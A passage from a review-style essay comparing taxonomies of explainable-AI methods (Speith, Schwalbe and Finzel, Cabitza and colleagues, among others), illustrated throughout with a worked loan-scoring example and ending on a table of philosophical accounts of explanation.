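In the four-neuron version of the loan formula, our applicant's Shapley values explain processing. To explain representation, we would point out that the fourth hidden neuron detects income and savings together, which is true whoever applies. An explanation-producing network would print "refused because you have no savings" alongside its decision. Such a network learns its sentences from explanations that people wrote, so a plausible sentence doesn't prove that savings decided the case. Lipton gives the same warning about text explanations in general.

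Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give a few reasons for using two taxonomies in one review. Most recent research concerned deep learning, and the split between model-agnostic and model-specific methods doesn't organise that research well, because agnostic methods such as SHAP are routinely used on deep networks. They also argue that someone debugging a network may need either the trace or the data structure, depending on how the network failed. The main taxonomy can't be used to choose between these, since it records the architecture and the form of the explanation, but not which part of the network the explanation is about.

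Neither scheme just subdivides the other's categories. The main tree separates a gradient-based method for convolutional networks from a relevance method for recurrent ones, while the deep-learning taxonomy puts both under salience mapping. Conversely, the main tree groups some methods under simplification for multilayer networks that the deep-learning taxonomy lists under both processing and representation.

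Proxy models correspond to simplification, salience maps to feature relevance, and generated sentences to text explanations. The roles of layers, neurons and directions have no counterpart among the main tree's six types. The nearest is visualisation, but that describes how a result is displayed. Attention and disentangled representations have no clear counterpart either. The review discusses networks redesigned to be readable, such as RETAIN, a recurrent network that uses attention to pick out influential past events. But it places them under post-hoc explanation, where models built to be understandable don't belong. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (2019) describes a scheme that puts hybrids of transparent and black-box models under transparency, which seems more natural.

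The deep-learning taxonomy also helps people decide how to test an explanation. They can test a proxy model by comparing its answers with the network's, but a claim about representation needs an indirect test. To check TCAV, researchers trained versions of a network on images with a class name printed on them, sometimes the wrong name. TCAV should find a strong response to the printed text only in the versions that rely on it. For explanation-producing networks, Gilpin and colleagues suggest human evaluation, but warn that an unreasonable explanation may reflect a fault in either the explanation or the network's reasoning.

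### A branch for every architecture

Sorting explanations by model family works best for someone who already has a model. A bank that scores loans with a random forest can go straight to tree ensembles and skip everything about images. By contrast, Paterakis and colleagues sort post-hoc methods by scope and put Grad-CAM in the same cell as LIME and SHAP, so the bank would have to find out for itself that Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network.

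The model family also matters because it affects how hard an explanation is to compute. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study this mathematically. One of their explanations is the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. For our applicant it is the lack of savings, since the bank refuses everyone without them. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for a linear classifier but NP-complete for a decision tree, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. Exact Shapley values, by contrast, are easy to compute for a single tree but intractable for a linear classifier under standard assumptions, even with independent features.

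These results support a finer division than the tree's. Both families are "transparent", but a different type of explanation is easy to compute for each. The difficulty of explaining an ensemble also depends on the models it combines. Several types of explanation remain tractable for an ensemble of a few decision trees, while combining just two linear models makes explanation intractable in every setting studied.

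Knowing the model family can also improve the explanation. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that a model-specific method can use details of the model that an agnostic one ignores, and *Transparent AI* (2025) calls model-specific methods generally more precise. A bank that can inspect its own model's internals therefore has little reason to limit itself to LIME, but an outside auditor who can only query the model can't use the methods in most of the taxonomy's branches.

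Dividing explanations by model family means that some methods appear more than once. LIME appears under both model-agnostic methods and convolutional networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through a network to the inputs, appears under both convolutional and recurrent networks. Mimic learning, in which a readable model learns from a network's outputs, appears under both multilayer and recurrent networks. A reader who follows one branch may miss a suitable method listed under another.

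The tree also dates quickly. It has no branch for transformers (the architecture behind today's language models), graph networks or image generators. Transformers appear only briefly, in a discussion of hybrids. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its actions, also gets only a passing mention. Symbolic regression is missing from the six families of transparent models.

The obvious fix is to add branches. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) puts "LLM-specific explainability" next to intrinsic, model-agnostic and data-related explainability, and some newer schemes subdivide transformers by type. But new models don't always fit on one branch. Billa and colleagues test a generalized additive neural network, which could be classed as either a transparent additive model or an opaque neural network. *GFGE* (2026) notes that hybrid methods can validly carry several labels, which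 a strict tree doesn't allow.

Gilpin and colleagues' categories need less updating than a division by model family, because a transformer also has layers, neurons and directions to study. But if attention makes a network explanation-producing, nearly every language model now falls into that category, even though its designers added attention to improve performance. Gilpin and colleagues note that the units controlling attention aren't trained to produce readable explanations.

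Three of the 2020 authors later worked with Guidotti and others on a review subtitled *What we know and what is left to attain Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2023). It sorts 410 articles under data explainability, model explainability, post-hoc explainability and the assessment of explanations, so model family is no longer the top-level division. Model family still seems worth recording as a label on each method, with as many values as apply, because the bank with the random forest needs to know which methods will run on it.

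## Speith (2022), who compares how eleven papers classify the same methods

Speith compares eleven papers published between 2019 and 2021, including Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' review. Each proposes, contains or refers to a taxonomy of explanation methods. Speith picked papers he considered representative instead of searching the literature systematically, so we can't use his comparison to estimate how common a given disagreement is. But it gives enough detail to work out why experts classify the same methods differently.

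### Four ways to build a taxonomy

One way to classify methods is by how they get information out of a model, which Speith calls their functioning. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, mostly classify methods this way. They separate methods that test the model's response to small changes in the input (local perturbations) from methods that use its internal structure. A further category, meta-explanations, goes beyond single predictions to the model's general behaviour. An example is SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which collects heatmaps for many images and groups the similar ones. For an image classifier's "horse" predictions, it produced four groups, and in two of them the classifier was detecting a copyright tag. Speith adds two categories from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, architecture modification and examples. He recommends this approach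 to people who want to develop new methods, since it shows which working principles already exist.

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) mostly sorts methods by what they return: feature importance, a surrogate model or examples. Speith thinks this suits people choosing a method for an application, who usually know what kind of explanation their users need. In his view, almost anyone can follow examples and feature scores, while surrogate models are for readers with a solid background in machine learning. That seems too general, because most loan applicants could follow the three-question loan tree, which is a surrogate when an auditor fits it to the bank's decisions.

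Five of the eleven papers describe each method on several separate dimensions, which Speith calls the conceptual approach. He recommends it for an overview of the whole field. It also suits work across disciplines, because anyone can add a dimension without changing the others. But the usual dimensions are technical, so a psychologist who wants to know which explanations people find easy to understand learns little from the label "model-agnostic".

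The remaining four papers, including Barredo Arrieta and colleagues', mix these approaches. They divide methods by stage and applicability, and then into simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith recommends them to newcomers because they cover many methods, but he warns that the lowest level is "highly misleading", because the four categories look mutually exclusive but LIME plausibly belongs in all of them. Two of the papers also leave local and visual explanations out of the model-specific branch, although a gradient-based heatmap is model-specific, local and visual. Recommending these papers to newcomers is odd, because newcomers are the least likely to notice such problems.

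Only one paper sorts methods mainly by functioning and only one mainly by result, and both mix the two criteria. Samek and Müller sort by functioning but include a category for surrogates, which are a result. McDermid and colleagues sort by result but divide feature importance into perturbation-based and gradient-based methods, which differ in functioning. "How does it work?" and "what does it return?" are probably better treated as two questions any taxonomist can ask than as two schools.

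### Six cells, not eight

Speith finds that all eleven papers share only three distinctions: stage, applicability and scope. *Explainable AI needs formalization* defines scope precisely for feature attributions. A global attribution e depends only on the model, while a local attribution e(x) also depends on the input x. The Shapley values from the loan example are local by this definition, because the value for income, measured against the all-zero reference, is 2 for our refused applicant and 3 for the applicant who gets the loan.

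Three two-way choices would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. But for Speith, applicability concerns only post-hoc methods. That leaves two ante-hoc cells, one for each scope, and 2 × 2 post-hoc cells:

2 + (2 × 2) = 6

| Stage | Applicability | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ante-hoc | does not apply | one applicant's path through the bank's own tree | the bank's whole tree |
| Post-hoc | model-agnostic | LIME | a tree fitted to the bank's decisions |
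| Post-hoc | model-specific | Integrated Gradients | TCAV |

Vilone and Longo, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also divide only post-hoc methods into model-specific and model-agnostic. They remark that nearly all ante-hoc methods are model-specific. Labelling ante-hoc methods as model-specific would still fill only six cells, because no methods would be left for "ante-hoc and model-agnostic".

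Innani and colleagues treat the three dimensions as independent in their review of computational pathology, but their definitions contradict this. They define an intrinsic (ante-hoc) explanation as part of the model's own computation and a model-agnostic method as one that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so no method can be both. Their supplementary table of 21 methods is consistent with Speith's count. All three intrinsic methods are model-specific, while nine of the 18 post-hoc methods are model-specific, eight are model-agnostic, and one, SHAP, can be either.

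At most ten of the 21 methods are both post-hoc and model-specific. Innani and colleagues find that most methods in their field are post-hoc, model-specific and local, but they presumably mean the methods that pathology researchers use most. This clustering doesn't show that the categories depend on each other, because researchers can heavily favour one combination even when every combination is possible.

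Some papers add values between the extremes. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) puts "cohort" between local and global, for explanations that cover a subgroup, such as all applicants without savings. It also puts methods for a whole class of models, such as linear ones, between model-specific and model-agnostic. With three values each for scope and applicability, the six cells become 3 + (3 × 3) = 12.

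Even when taxonomists agree on the dimensions, they can disagree about where a method belongs. Vilone and Longo's 2020 review lists layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as model-agnostic, while Innani and colleagues list it as model-specific. LRP works on more than neural networks (Samek and Müller mention support vector machines), but it needs access to the layers of a model's computation. Vilone and Longo define model-agnostic methods as ones that ignore a model's internal components, so their label is wrong by their own definition. The mistake would matter to an auditor who can only query the bank's model, because they couldn't use LRP.

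### The conflicts, method by method

Speith compares how several of the papers, including reviews by Angelov and colleagues and by Belle and Papantonis, classify individual methods. The labels below come from that comparison.

| Method | Labels in different papers |
|---|---|
| LIME | surrogate model; simplification; feature importance |
| SHAP | feature-oriented; feature relevance; feature importance |
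| DeepLIFT | feature relevance; perturbation-based; leveraging structure |
| Integrated Gradients | feature relevance; gradient-based; local perturbations |
| TCAV | concept model; meta-explanation |
| Counterfactuals | local explanation; example-based explanation |

The papers agree on what LIME does, but they give it three labels for two reasons. The first is that "surrogate model" and "simplification" are two names for the same category. "Simplification" is a poor name because, as Speith points out, a reader could take it to mean changing the original model, as architecture modification does. The second is that this category overlaps with "feature importance", since the surrogate's coefficients serve as importance scores.

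SHAP's three labels are near-synonyms, but it also fits more than one category, as LIME does. Vilone and Longo's 2020 review describes SHAP as building an interpretable approximation of the original model, which would make it a surrogate too. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) counts it as a combination of surrogates and occlusion (hiding parts of the input). The taxonomists Speith compares happened to classify SHAP by the same aspect and LIME by different ones.

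The classifications of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are harder to reconcile. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based but not Integrated Gradients, while Samek and Müller do the reverse. They seem to directly contradict each other about how two well-documented methods work.

Most of it comes from the word "perturbation". When Samek and Müller introduce methods that test a model's response to local perturbations, they give the use of gradients as an example. This makes mathematical sense, because a gradient is the effect of a tiny change in the input divided by the size of the change. If we treat the loan formula as a smooth function f(I, S, D) and give our applicant a small amount of savings h, the score rises at a rate of

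[f(1, h, 0) − f(1, 0, 0)] / h = (2 + 3h − 2) / h = 3

which is also the gradient for savings at that point. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes like this along a path, so Samek and Müller can reasonably put it under perturbations. McDermid and colleagues treat perturbation and gradient as alternatives, so the same method goes on the other side.

Of the six methods in the table, DeepLIFT comes closest to a real disagreement. Samek and Müller's label is easy to defend, because DeepLIFT passes its scores backwards through the network's layers. McDermid and colleagues had only two categories, gradient-based and perturbation-based. They may have chosen the second because DeepLIFT uses the whole difference between an input and a reference instead of ordinary gradients. If that was their reasoning, the two papers agree about the facts, but "perturbation-based" is still misleading because it suggests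 that DeepLIFT tries out many altered inputs, as LIME does.

Drawing the line elsewhere avoids the swap. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* groups surrogates with perturbation, and gradients with modified backpropagation, because only the second group also produces scores for a network's hidden neurons as a by-product. Innani and colleagues list DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients together as backpropagation-based, so a user can see that both methods need access to the inside of the model.

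TCAV's labels, "concept model" and "meta-explanation", are compatible because they describe different aspects of its explanations. "Concept model" describes the terms in which the explanation is expressed, while "meta-explanation" describes its breadth, because TCAV summarises a model's sensitivity to a concept over the whole dataset. However, TCAV fits Samek and Müller's broad description of meta-explanations but not Speith's narrower one. Speith says that meta-explanations are built from explanations that other methods have produced, and TCAV works directly on the network's activations.

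Counterfactuals are a simpler case of overlap, because "local" describes how much an explanation covers and "example-based" describes its form. Our applicant's counterfactual is local because it concerns one refusal, and example-based because it describes an imaginary applicant who would have got the loan. Innani and colleagues define example-based methods as ones that present "real cases", but they include counterfactuals, which they describe as hypothetical edits. A loan officer who wants to see past borrowers would therefore have to check whether a method's examples are real or hypothetical.

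### A combined taxonomy

Speith's main remedy is to add two dimensions, functioning and result, to the three core dimensions of the conceptual approach. He also includes output format, problem type and input data type, for a total of eight dimensions. A method can have several labels on one dimension.

LIME can then be classified as a post-hoc, model-agnostic, local method that works by perturbation and returns both a surrogate model and feature relevance, with no need to choose between the last two.

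Speith's functioning dimension doesn't settle the swap between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. It has categories for perturbation and for leveraging structure, and he gives gradients as a popular way of leveraging structure. Samek and Müller, from whom he takes both categories, put gradients under perturbation. He could give Integrated Gradients both labels, but readers would learn only that taxonomists use the words differently. The dimension needs a definition of perturbation to settle this case.

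Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, divide explanations by output format into numeric, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed ones. Speith adds arguments, which present the features for and against a decision, and models, for methods that output a model without further processing. He supports classifying by format because it affects who can use an explanation. Numbers may not suit laypeople, and text takes time to read.

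But format often depends on how someone chooses to display the result. In Speith's comparison, Vilone and Longo classify SHAP as numerical and Integrated Gradients as visual. For our loan applicant, both methods return 2, 0 and 0 against the all-zero reference. A bank could print these numbers, draw them as bars or turn them into a sentence. Sokol and Flach describe LIME's output as visual, while Vilone and Longo call it mixed. Output format is useful for describing a particular piece of software, but it's an unreliable way to classify a method.

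Speith admits that his taxonomy still puts TCAV and counterfactuals in the same result category, feature relevance, although they deal with very different features. A counterfactual changes an input the model already has, such as savings, while TCAV measures the influence of a concept a user defines. He suggests subcategories for the type of feature. The two methods already have different scope labels, since TCAV is global and a counterfactual is local, but someone searching by result alone would find them together. "Relevance" is also an awkward word for a counterfactual, which doesn't score features.

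Speith considers adding fidelity as a further dimension, because an explanation that misrepresents the model is dangerous when the stakes are high. Fidelity would be hard to record as a fixed label because it can vary from one input to another, as it did for the loan surrogate.

### What extra dimensions cost

Sokol and Flach propose a fact sheet for every explanation method, with 36 properties in five groups: nine functional, ten operational, eleven about usability, four about safety and two about validation. If each property had only two possible values, there would be 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion. The scheme has too many dimensions to be a useful map of the field, and Speith objects that it loses the overview people want from a taxonomy.

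Classifications also become less reliable as the number of properties grows. If two people agree on each property 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they would agree on all eight of Speith's dimensions for about 66% of methods (0.95⁸), but on all 36 of Sokol and Flach's properties for only about 16% (0.95³⁶). Real agreement might well be lower, because many of the properties require a judgement or a paragraph of discussion.

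Still, the long list includes important properties, such as how much an explanation reveals about the model and its training data, and whether the explainee can act on it. Telling a borrower to pay off an existing loan is more helpful than telling them that they are the wrong age. Sokol and Flach's example fact sheet for LIME also describes a problem that isn't apparent from the label "local". By default, LIME's software sorts numerical features into ranges before it creates variations on the input. The variations therefore spread over the data more widely than a local method's should, so LIME has to give the distant ones less weight.

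Sokol and Flach acknowledge that completing a sheet takes a lot of time and labour, so they suggest that the whole research community help fill in the sheets gradually. Reading sheets with 36 properties each seems sensible for someone who has narrowed the choice to two methods, but it would be impractical for searching the whole field.

### A database and a tree of questions

Speith's second remedy is a database where people can search and sort methods by these dimensions. Sokol and Flach had already planned a website where developers and users could submit fact sheets, and Speith wants to add searching and direct comparison. A psychologist could filter by result or output format and ignore the technical columns.

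A database would make gaps and conflicts much easier to find, but only if contributors applied the labels consistently. Otherwise, whether a search finds LRP would depend on whether the person who entered it followed Vilone and Longo or Innani and colleagues. The database would need a written definition for each label and, ideally, the name of the person who applied it. Terminology is unlikely to become consistent by itself. In a later talk on taxonomies for evaluating explanations, Speith reported nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, again with synonyms and overlapping terms.

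His third remedy is a decision tree whose questions lead a user to a suitable method. It is inspired by AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), an open-source IBM toolkit that Arya and colleagues present in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. The first three questions in their tree are whether the explanation should be static or interactive, whether it should describe the data or the model, and whether it should be local or global. The last two are whether the explanation should come from the model itself or from a post-hoc method, and what form it should take.

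Arya and colleagues try the tree on a bank's lending decisions. A loan officer who wants to check an approval chooses a static, local, post-hoc explanation of the model in the form of samples. This leads to ProtoDash, which finds similar past applicants. A refused applicant makes the same choices until the last step, where choosing features instead of samples leads to the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). CEM finds the smallest additions to the applicant's profile that would change the decision, which for our applicant means savings. An executive who wants to understand the whole model chooses a global surrogate and reaches ProfWeight, which uses a complex network to improve the training of a simpler model.

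The questions are easy to answer and start from what a person needs. But LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all belong in the refused applicant's category. The applicant gets a contrastive explanation because that's what the toolkit includes in that category. With a larger toolkit, the tree would need at least one more question, such as whether the person wants to know what counted in the decision or what to change.

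Speith would also let questions recur in different parts of the tree, so that people with different purposes can reach the same method. An example from Arya and colleagues supports this. Their toolkit includes a method that learns short yes-or-no rules, and they list this method as directly interpretable. They add that the executive could train it on the complex model's predictions, which would make it a surrogate, but someone who followed the executive's branch would not find it there.

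The tree also has no question about whether the user can see inside the model. The toolkit's software does separate methods that only query a model from those that generally need its internals, such as CEM. The bank can run CEM for a refused applicant, but an outside auditor who gives the same answers would be led to a method they can't use. A question about access near the top would prevent this and cover applicability, the only core dimension the tree leaves out.

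## Schwalbe and Finzel (2024), who merge more than fifty surveys

In *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2024) searched the literature for surveys and merged their categories into a single tree, whereas Speith compares eleven papers that he chose himself. Schwalbe and Finzel's article first appeared in 2023 and then in a 2024 volume of its journal, but the surveys it merges date from early 2021 or earlier.

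Schwalbe worked at the car-parts maker Continental, and the paper cites a draft safety standard for road vehicles that requires explainable machine-learning components. This may be why the tree also works as a checklist for people who must specify an explanation system before they build it.

### How they built it

Schwalbe and Finzel ran two searches on Google Scholar for work from 2010 to 2021. One combined words for machine learning, explanation and taxonomies, and the other used only "XAI" and "XAI survey". For each query, they read the first 300 titles and then the abstracts of the promising papers. They then followed the references to further reviews, and added surveys and toolboxes that the journal's reviewers suggested.

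Schwalbe and Finzel took categories from more than 70 surveys, most of them from 2019 to 2021. They describe more than 50 of these individually, mainly the most cited. They also classify more than 50 explanation methods, chosen for variety and recency. For the general surveys, they rate the level of detail from 1 to 5 and say whom each one suits. They give Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' review a 1 and recommend it to practitioners and researchers, whereas Speith recommends its taxonomy to newcomers.

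Schwalbe and Finzel built their tree by collecting the terms used in the surveys, grouping the synonyms and arranging the result by "practical considerations". They set no minimum number of surveys for including a category, and some entries rest on a single citation. That makes sense for a tree that aims to be complete, but a category's inclusion shows only that somebody found it useful, not that it separates methods well or that two people would apply it in the same way.

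The rule also brings disagreements between surveys into the tree. Schwalbe and Finzel, citing a survey on medical images, list support vector machines as transparent as long as the function that shapes the decision boundary isn't too complex. Guidotti et al. and Barredo Arrieta et al., two of the best-known surveys in their collection, treat these models as black boxes.

### Three branches

The top level follows the steps of building an explanation system: define the problem, choose an explainer and measure the result.

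| Branch | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | task | task type; input data type |
| | interpretability of the model | intrinsic; blended; self-explaining; post-hoc |
| Explainer | input | required input; portability; locality |
| | output | object of explanation; output type; presentation |
| | interactivity | interaction task; explanation process |
| | mathematical constraints | linearity; monotonicity; satisfiability; number of iterations; size |
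| Metrics | functionally grounded | eleven metrics, including fidelity, stability and consistency |
| | human-grounded | five, including effectiveness and time efficiency |
| | application-grounded | six, including satisfaction and better human judgment |

In this tree, "portability" means applicability and "locality" means scope. A blended model, such as a neural network whose outputs must obey logical rules, is partly readable. A self-explaining model returns an explanation along with each prediction. Satisfiability means that a solver, a program that checks logical or mathematical conditions, can work with the explanation directly.

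Schwalbe and Finzel follow Doshi-Velez and Kim in dividing metrics by how much they involve people. Functionally grounded metrics need no human feedback. Human-grounded metrics test people on a simplified task, and application-grounded metrics test the explanation in its intended use.

Stage appears in the first branch, as a property of the model. This placement is good because a bank that replaces its formula with a readable tree has changed its model and may not need a separate explainer.

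Schwalbe and Finzel define the explanandum as what is to be explained, which "usually encompasses a model". For our refused applicant, the explanandum is therefore the bank's whole formula, and only the label "local" indicates that the explanation is about the refusal. An applicant who asks "why was I refused?" and an auditor who asks "how does the bank decide?" thus have the same explanandum. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, allows the explanandum to be either a model or one of its decisions, and Cabitza and colleagues use the word in a narrower, philosophical sense.

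Schwalbe and Finzel add to the confusion over terminology by using "object of explanation" both as a synonym for the explanandum and as the name of a category under output. The category covers the model's processing, its inner representations, its development during training, its uncertainty and the data. It does give training-data attribution a natural place, under development during training.

### The refused loan, entry by entry

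The first two branches classify the applicant's Shapley values (against the all-zero reference) and the counterfactual "add savings" as follows.

| Entry | Shapley values | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | regression (the score) | classification (the decision) |
| Input data type | table | table |
| Interpretability of the model | post-hoc | post-hoc |
| Required input | model, applicant's file, reference | model, applicant's file, desired decision |
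| Portability | model-agnostic | model-agnostic |
| Locality | local | local |
| Object of explanation | processing | processing |
| Output type | feature importance | contrastive |
| Presentation | three numbers or a bar chart | one sentence |
| Interaction task and process | none; static | none; static |
| Linearity and monotonicity | yes, since the values add up | do not apply |
| Satisfiability | yes | yes |
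| Number of iterations | up to 8 queries, one per group of features | 4 queries: the applicant and three single changes |
| Size | three values, one of them not zero | one changed feature |

These two explanations match on stage, applicability, scope and data modality, but they differ on this longer list. The first row is the most informative addition. The Shapley values divide up a score, while the counterfactual concerns which side of the threshold the applicant falls on. If the bank made every income worth 2.5 points instead of 2, the Shapley value for income would change and the counterfactual would stay the same.

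The metrics branch provides values instead of labels like these. Both explanations are faithful to the formula for this applicant, since the Shapley values add up to the 2-point difference from the reference and the bank approves the applicant once they have savings. Completeness, which measures how much of the input space an explanation holds for, is low for the counterfactual, because adding savings leads to approval for only one of the four kinds of applicant who have none. Consistency is perfect for both, because both methods only query the model and would give the same result if the bank switched to the equivalent four-neuron network.

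Other metrics require a study. Effectiveness measures how well a person's mental model matches the thing explained. To test it, a researcher could show applicants an explanation and ask them to predict the bank's other decisions. Someone who has read only "add savings" may well expect the bank to approve a person with savings and no income, which it wouldn't.

### Requirements and recipients

Schwalbe and Finzel's entries can describe either a method or a need, whereas most of the earlier schemes describe a method and leave readers to work out whether it suits them. A bank could use the tree to specify an explainer that handles tables and yes-or-no decisions, needs no access to the model's internals, and changes at most one feature. It could then add a target, such as nine in ten applicants understanding what to change. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets also cover validation, but evaluation is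 one of Schwalbe and Finzel's three main branches, so it is harder to overlook.

Schwalbe and Finzel also name the explainee, usually a person but possibly another software agent, as a component of the explanation system. Their taxonomy has no branch for the explainee because they leave the analysis of the explainee's background to other surveys. It covers explainees only indirectly, for example through the human-grounded metrics and through "accessibility", the effort it takes to understand an explanation.

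That omission mattered when Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025) adapted the tree to explanations that a language model writes on request, in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*. They found the audience poorly represented and added it to the problem definition, along with the goal of the explanation. Their example is a system that spots unusual events in drone images, such as a bus on a bike path. The drone's operator wants to know why the event is abnormal, a developer how the model detected it, and an auditor whether the decision followed policy. In Schwalbe and Finzel's tree, all three could be asking for a local explanation of the same model on the same data, so the difference between their questions would be hard to record.

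### What merging fixes and what it inherits

Merging helps with the duplicate names that Speith complains about. A reader who meets "pedagogical", "black-box" and "model-agnostic" in three papers learns that they mean the same thing, and that "portability", "translucency" and "transferability" also share one meaning.

Schwalbe and Finzel should probably have kept some of the merged terms separate. They treat fidelity, faithfulness, soundness and causality as one metric, but the auditor's tree has perfect fidelity and still doesn't show what causes the bank's decisions. They also use "surrogate" for any helper model behind a post-hoc explanation, even one that only approximates the importance of the inputs. They describe post-hoc methods in general as using such a model, although Integrated Gradients, which they class as post-hoc, doesn't use one. This broad use of "surrogate" obscures Guidotti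 and colleagues' distinction between imitating a model and inspecting it.

A merged taxonomy also can't contain what all its sources left out. The tree has no entry for the reference behind a Shapley value. It would distinguish SHAP's usual version, which needs data samples, from the all-zero version, which doesn't, but it would give two hand-picked references identical labels even if they gave opposite answers about savings. Merging the surveys didn't settle the basic definitions either. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for firmer foundations in the field, researchers still don't agree on what an explanation is, and feature-based explanations have no standard formal definition. Its example is LIME, whose users have to choose how large a neighbourhood to sample, although nobody has made explicit which aspect of the explanation that choice should control.

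Schwalbe and Finzel give little coverage to generative models, which produce text or images instead of a label or a number. The tree's task types are clustering, regression, classification, detection (finding objects in an image) and segmentation (dividing an image into regions). It omits generation, which is unsurprising given the age of the surveys.

Schwalbe and Finzel suggest extending the existing types, so that a method for explaining why a model chose a class can also explain why it assigned that class to a particular part of an image. The same approach works for a single word from a language model, since the model picks each word from a fixed list, but it doesn't explain why a whole paragraph makes the argument it does.

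Nejadgholi and colleagues add generation to the list of tasks. They find that the three branches still work for explanations written by language models, but that constraints such as linearity matter less and interactivity matters more, because users can ask follow-up questions. Most of their changes concern language models as explainers, and adding "generation" doesn't specify what an explanation of a generated page should contain.

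### Forty-one entries or seven

The second level of the tree has 41 entries, 22 of them metrics, and many divide further. Schwalbe and Finzel classify their example methods by only seven criteria, which they consider the most significant in the literature: task, stage, portability, locality, object of explanation, presentation and output type. All seven come from the first two branches. The table has no column for metrics or mathematical constraints, so the examples don't show whether people can classify methods by the whole tree.

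The table of seven criteria is much easier to search than the tree, but it loses some of the tree's useful detail. SHAP and LIME share a row, with the output type "feature importance/contrastive". The Contrastive Explanations Method from IBM's toolkit has the same codes, plus a label for image data. A loan officer couldn't tell from this table which method would give an applicant feature-importance scores and which would show them what to change.

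Even the short version contains mistakes. The text describes partial dependence plots as global, and individual conditional expectation plots, which chart the same relationship for a single case, as their local equivalent. The table reverses these labels. According to the text, transparent models are always model-specific, but the table marks LearnWithME, a medical decision-support system, as both transparent and model-agnostic. These mistakes are minor, and some are probably unavoidable when two people fill in more than 350 cells (over 50 methods on seven criteria). A table with all 41 entries would have more than 2,000 cells.

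The full tree is worth using when specifying a new system, since an overlooked requirement can cause more trouble than an hour with a long checklist. The seven columns are more practical for comparing many methods, preferably with separate rows for SHAP and LIME. Neither version records the order in which a hybrid method combines its steps. *GFGE*, a 2026 framework whose paper compares it with this taxonomy, does record that order.

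Schwalbe and Finzel don't expect their survey to stay complete, and they acknowledge that their search terms and current research trends biased what they found. They add that subfields may prefer finer distinctions or a different structure. Nejadgholi and colleagues kept the three branches but needed to rework the entries below them.

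## Cabitza and colleagues (2023), who start from explanandum, explanans and their relation

In *Quod erat demonstrandum?*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) start from the structure of an explanation, whereas Schwalbe and Finzel merge existing categories. For Cabitza and colleagues, an explanation has an explanandum (what needs explaining), several explanantia (the pieces of information that explain it) and a relation that links them. Philosophers of science have argued about these parts, especially the relation, since 1948.

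### Seventy years of argument about the relation

The terms come from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). One of its examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The explanandum is that the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The explanans consists of particular conditions (the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is in hot water) and general laws (glass and mercury expand when they get warmer, mercury more than glass, and glass conducts heat slowly). Together these statements imply that the mercury will drop at first, because the glass warms and expands before the mercury does, and then rise.

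Hempel and Oppenheim name only two parts of an explanation, both made up of sentences. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the event, "not that phenomenon itself", although Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, later used the word for either the sentence or the event. The relation between the two parts appears in the first of four conditions for a sound explanation, that the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must also contain general laws that the deduction needs, be testable at least in principle, and consist of true statements.

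The refused loan seems to fit this pattern:

law: score = 2I + S + 2IS − 3D, and the bank approves at 3 or more

conditions: I = 1, S = 0, D = 0

explanandum: the score is 2, and the bank refuses

If we replace the bank's formula with the applicant's linear surrogate, 2I + 3S − 3D, the deduction still gives a score of 2 and a refusal. But the surrogate is false as a general law, since it wrongly approves someone with savings and no income. The explanation therefore fails the fourth condition.

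Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss a proposal by Erasmus and colleagues to explain neural networks this way, treating a network's configuration as the law and its input as the condition. Schuster and Boge doubt that a network counts as a law, and they add that the proposal has little to do with what XAI researchers do. A deduction through millions of weights would also be far too long for anyone to follow.

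Valentino and Freitas (2022), in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, review more basic problems with deduction. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the elevation of the sun and the laws of light. We can also deduce the height of the pole from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, anyone who knows that our applicant scored 2 with no savings and no default can deduce that the applicant has a steady income, but the score isn't the reason the applicant has one.

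Another counterexample is a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. The law "men who take the pill don't get pregnant" is true and the deduction is valid, but the pills are irrelevant. Similarly, with the loan formula, "the bank refuses everyone who has a steady income and no savings" is true and implies our applicant's refusal, but the income is irrelevant because the bank refuses everyone without savings.

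Philosophers responded by changing the relation between explanandum and explanans. The first five accounts in the table follow Valentino and Freitas. The last is James Woodward's, as summarised in Yao's *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021). The loan examples assume that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Account | What the explanans does | The refused loan |
|---|---|---|
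| Deduction from laws | implies the explanandum | The formula and the applicant's file imply a refusal |
| High probability | makes the explanandum very likely | The bank refuses seven in eight applicants, and this person applied |
| Unification | yields many phenomena through one pattern of argument | One formula yields all eight decisions |
| Statistical relevance | changes the probability of the explanandum | The bank refuses everyone without savings, but three in four of those with savings |
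| Causal mechanism | is part of the causal history or the underlying mechanism | In the four-neuron version, the neuron for income and savings together stayed at zero |
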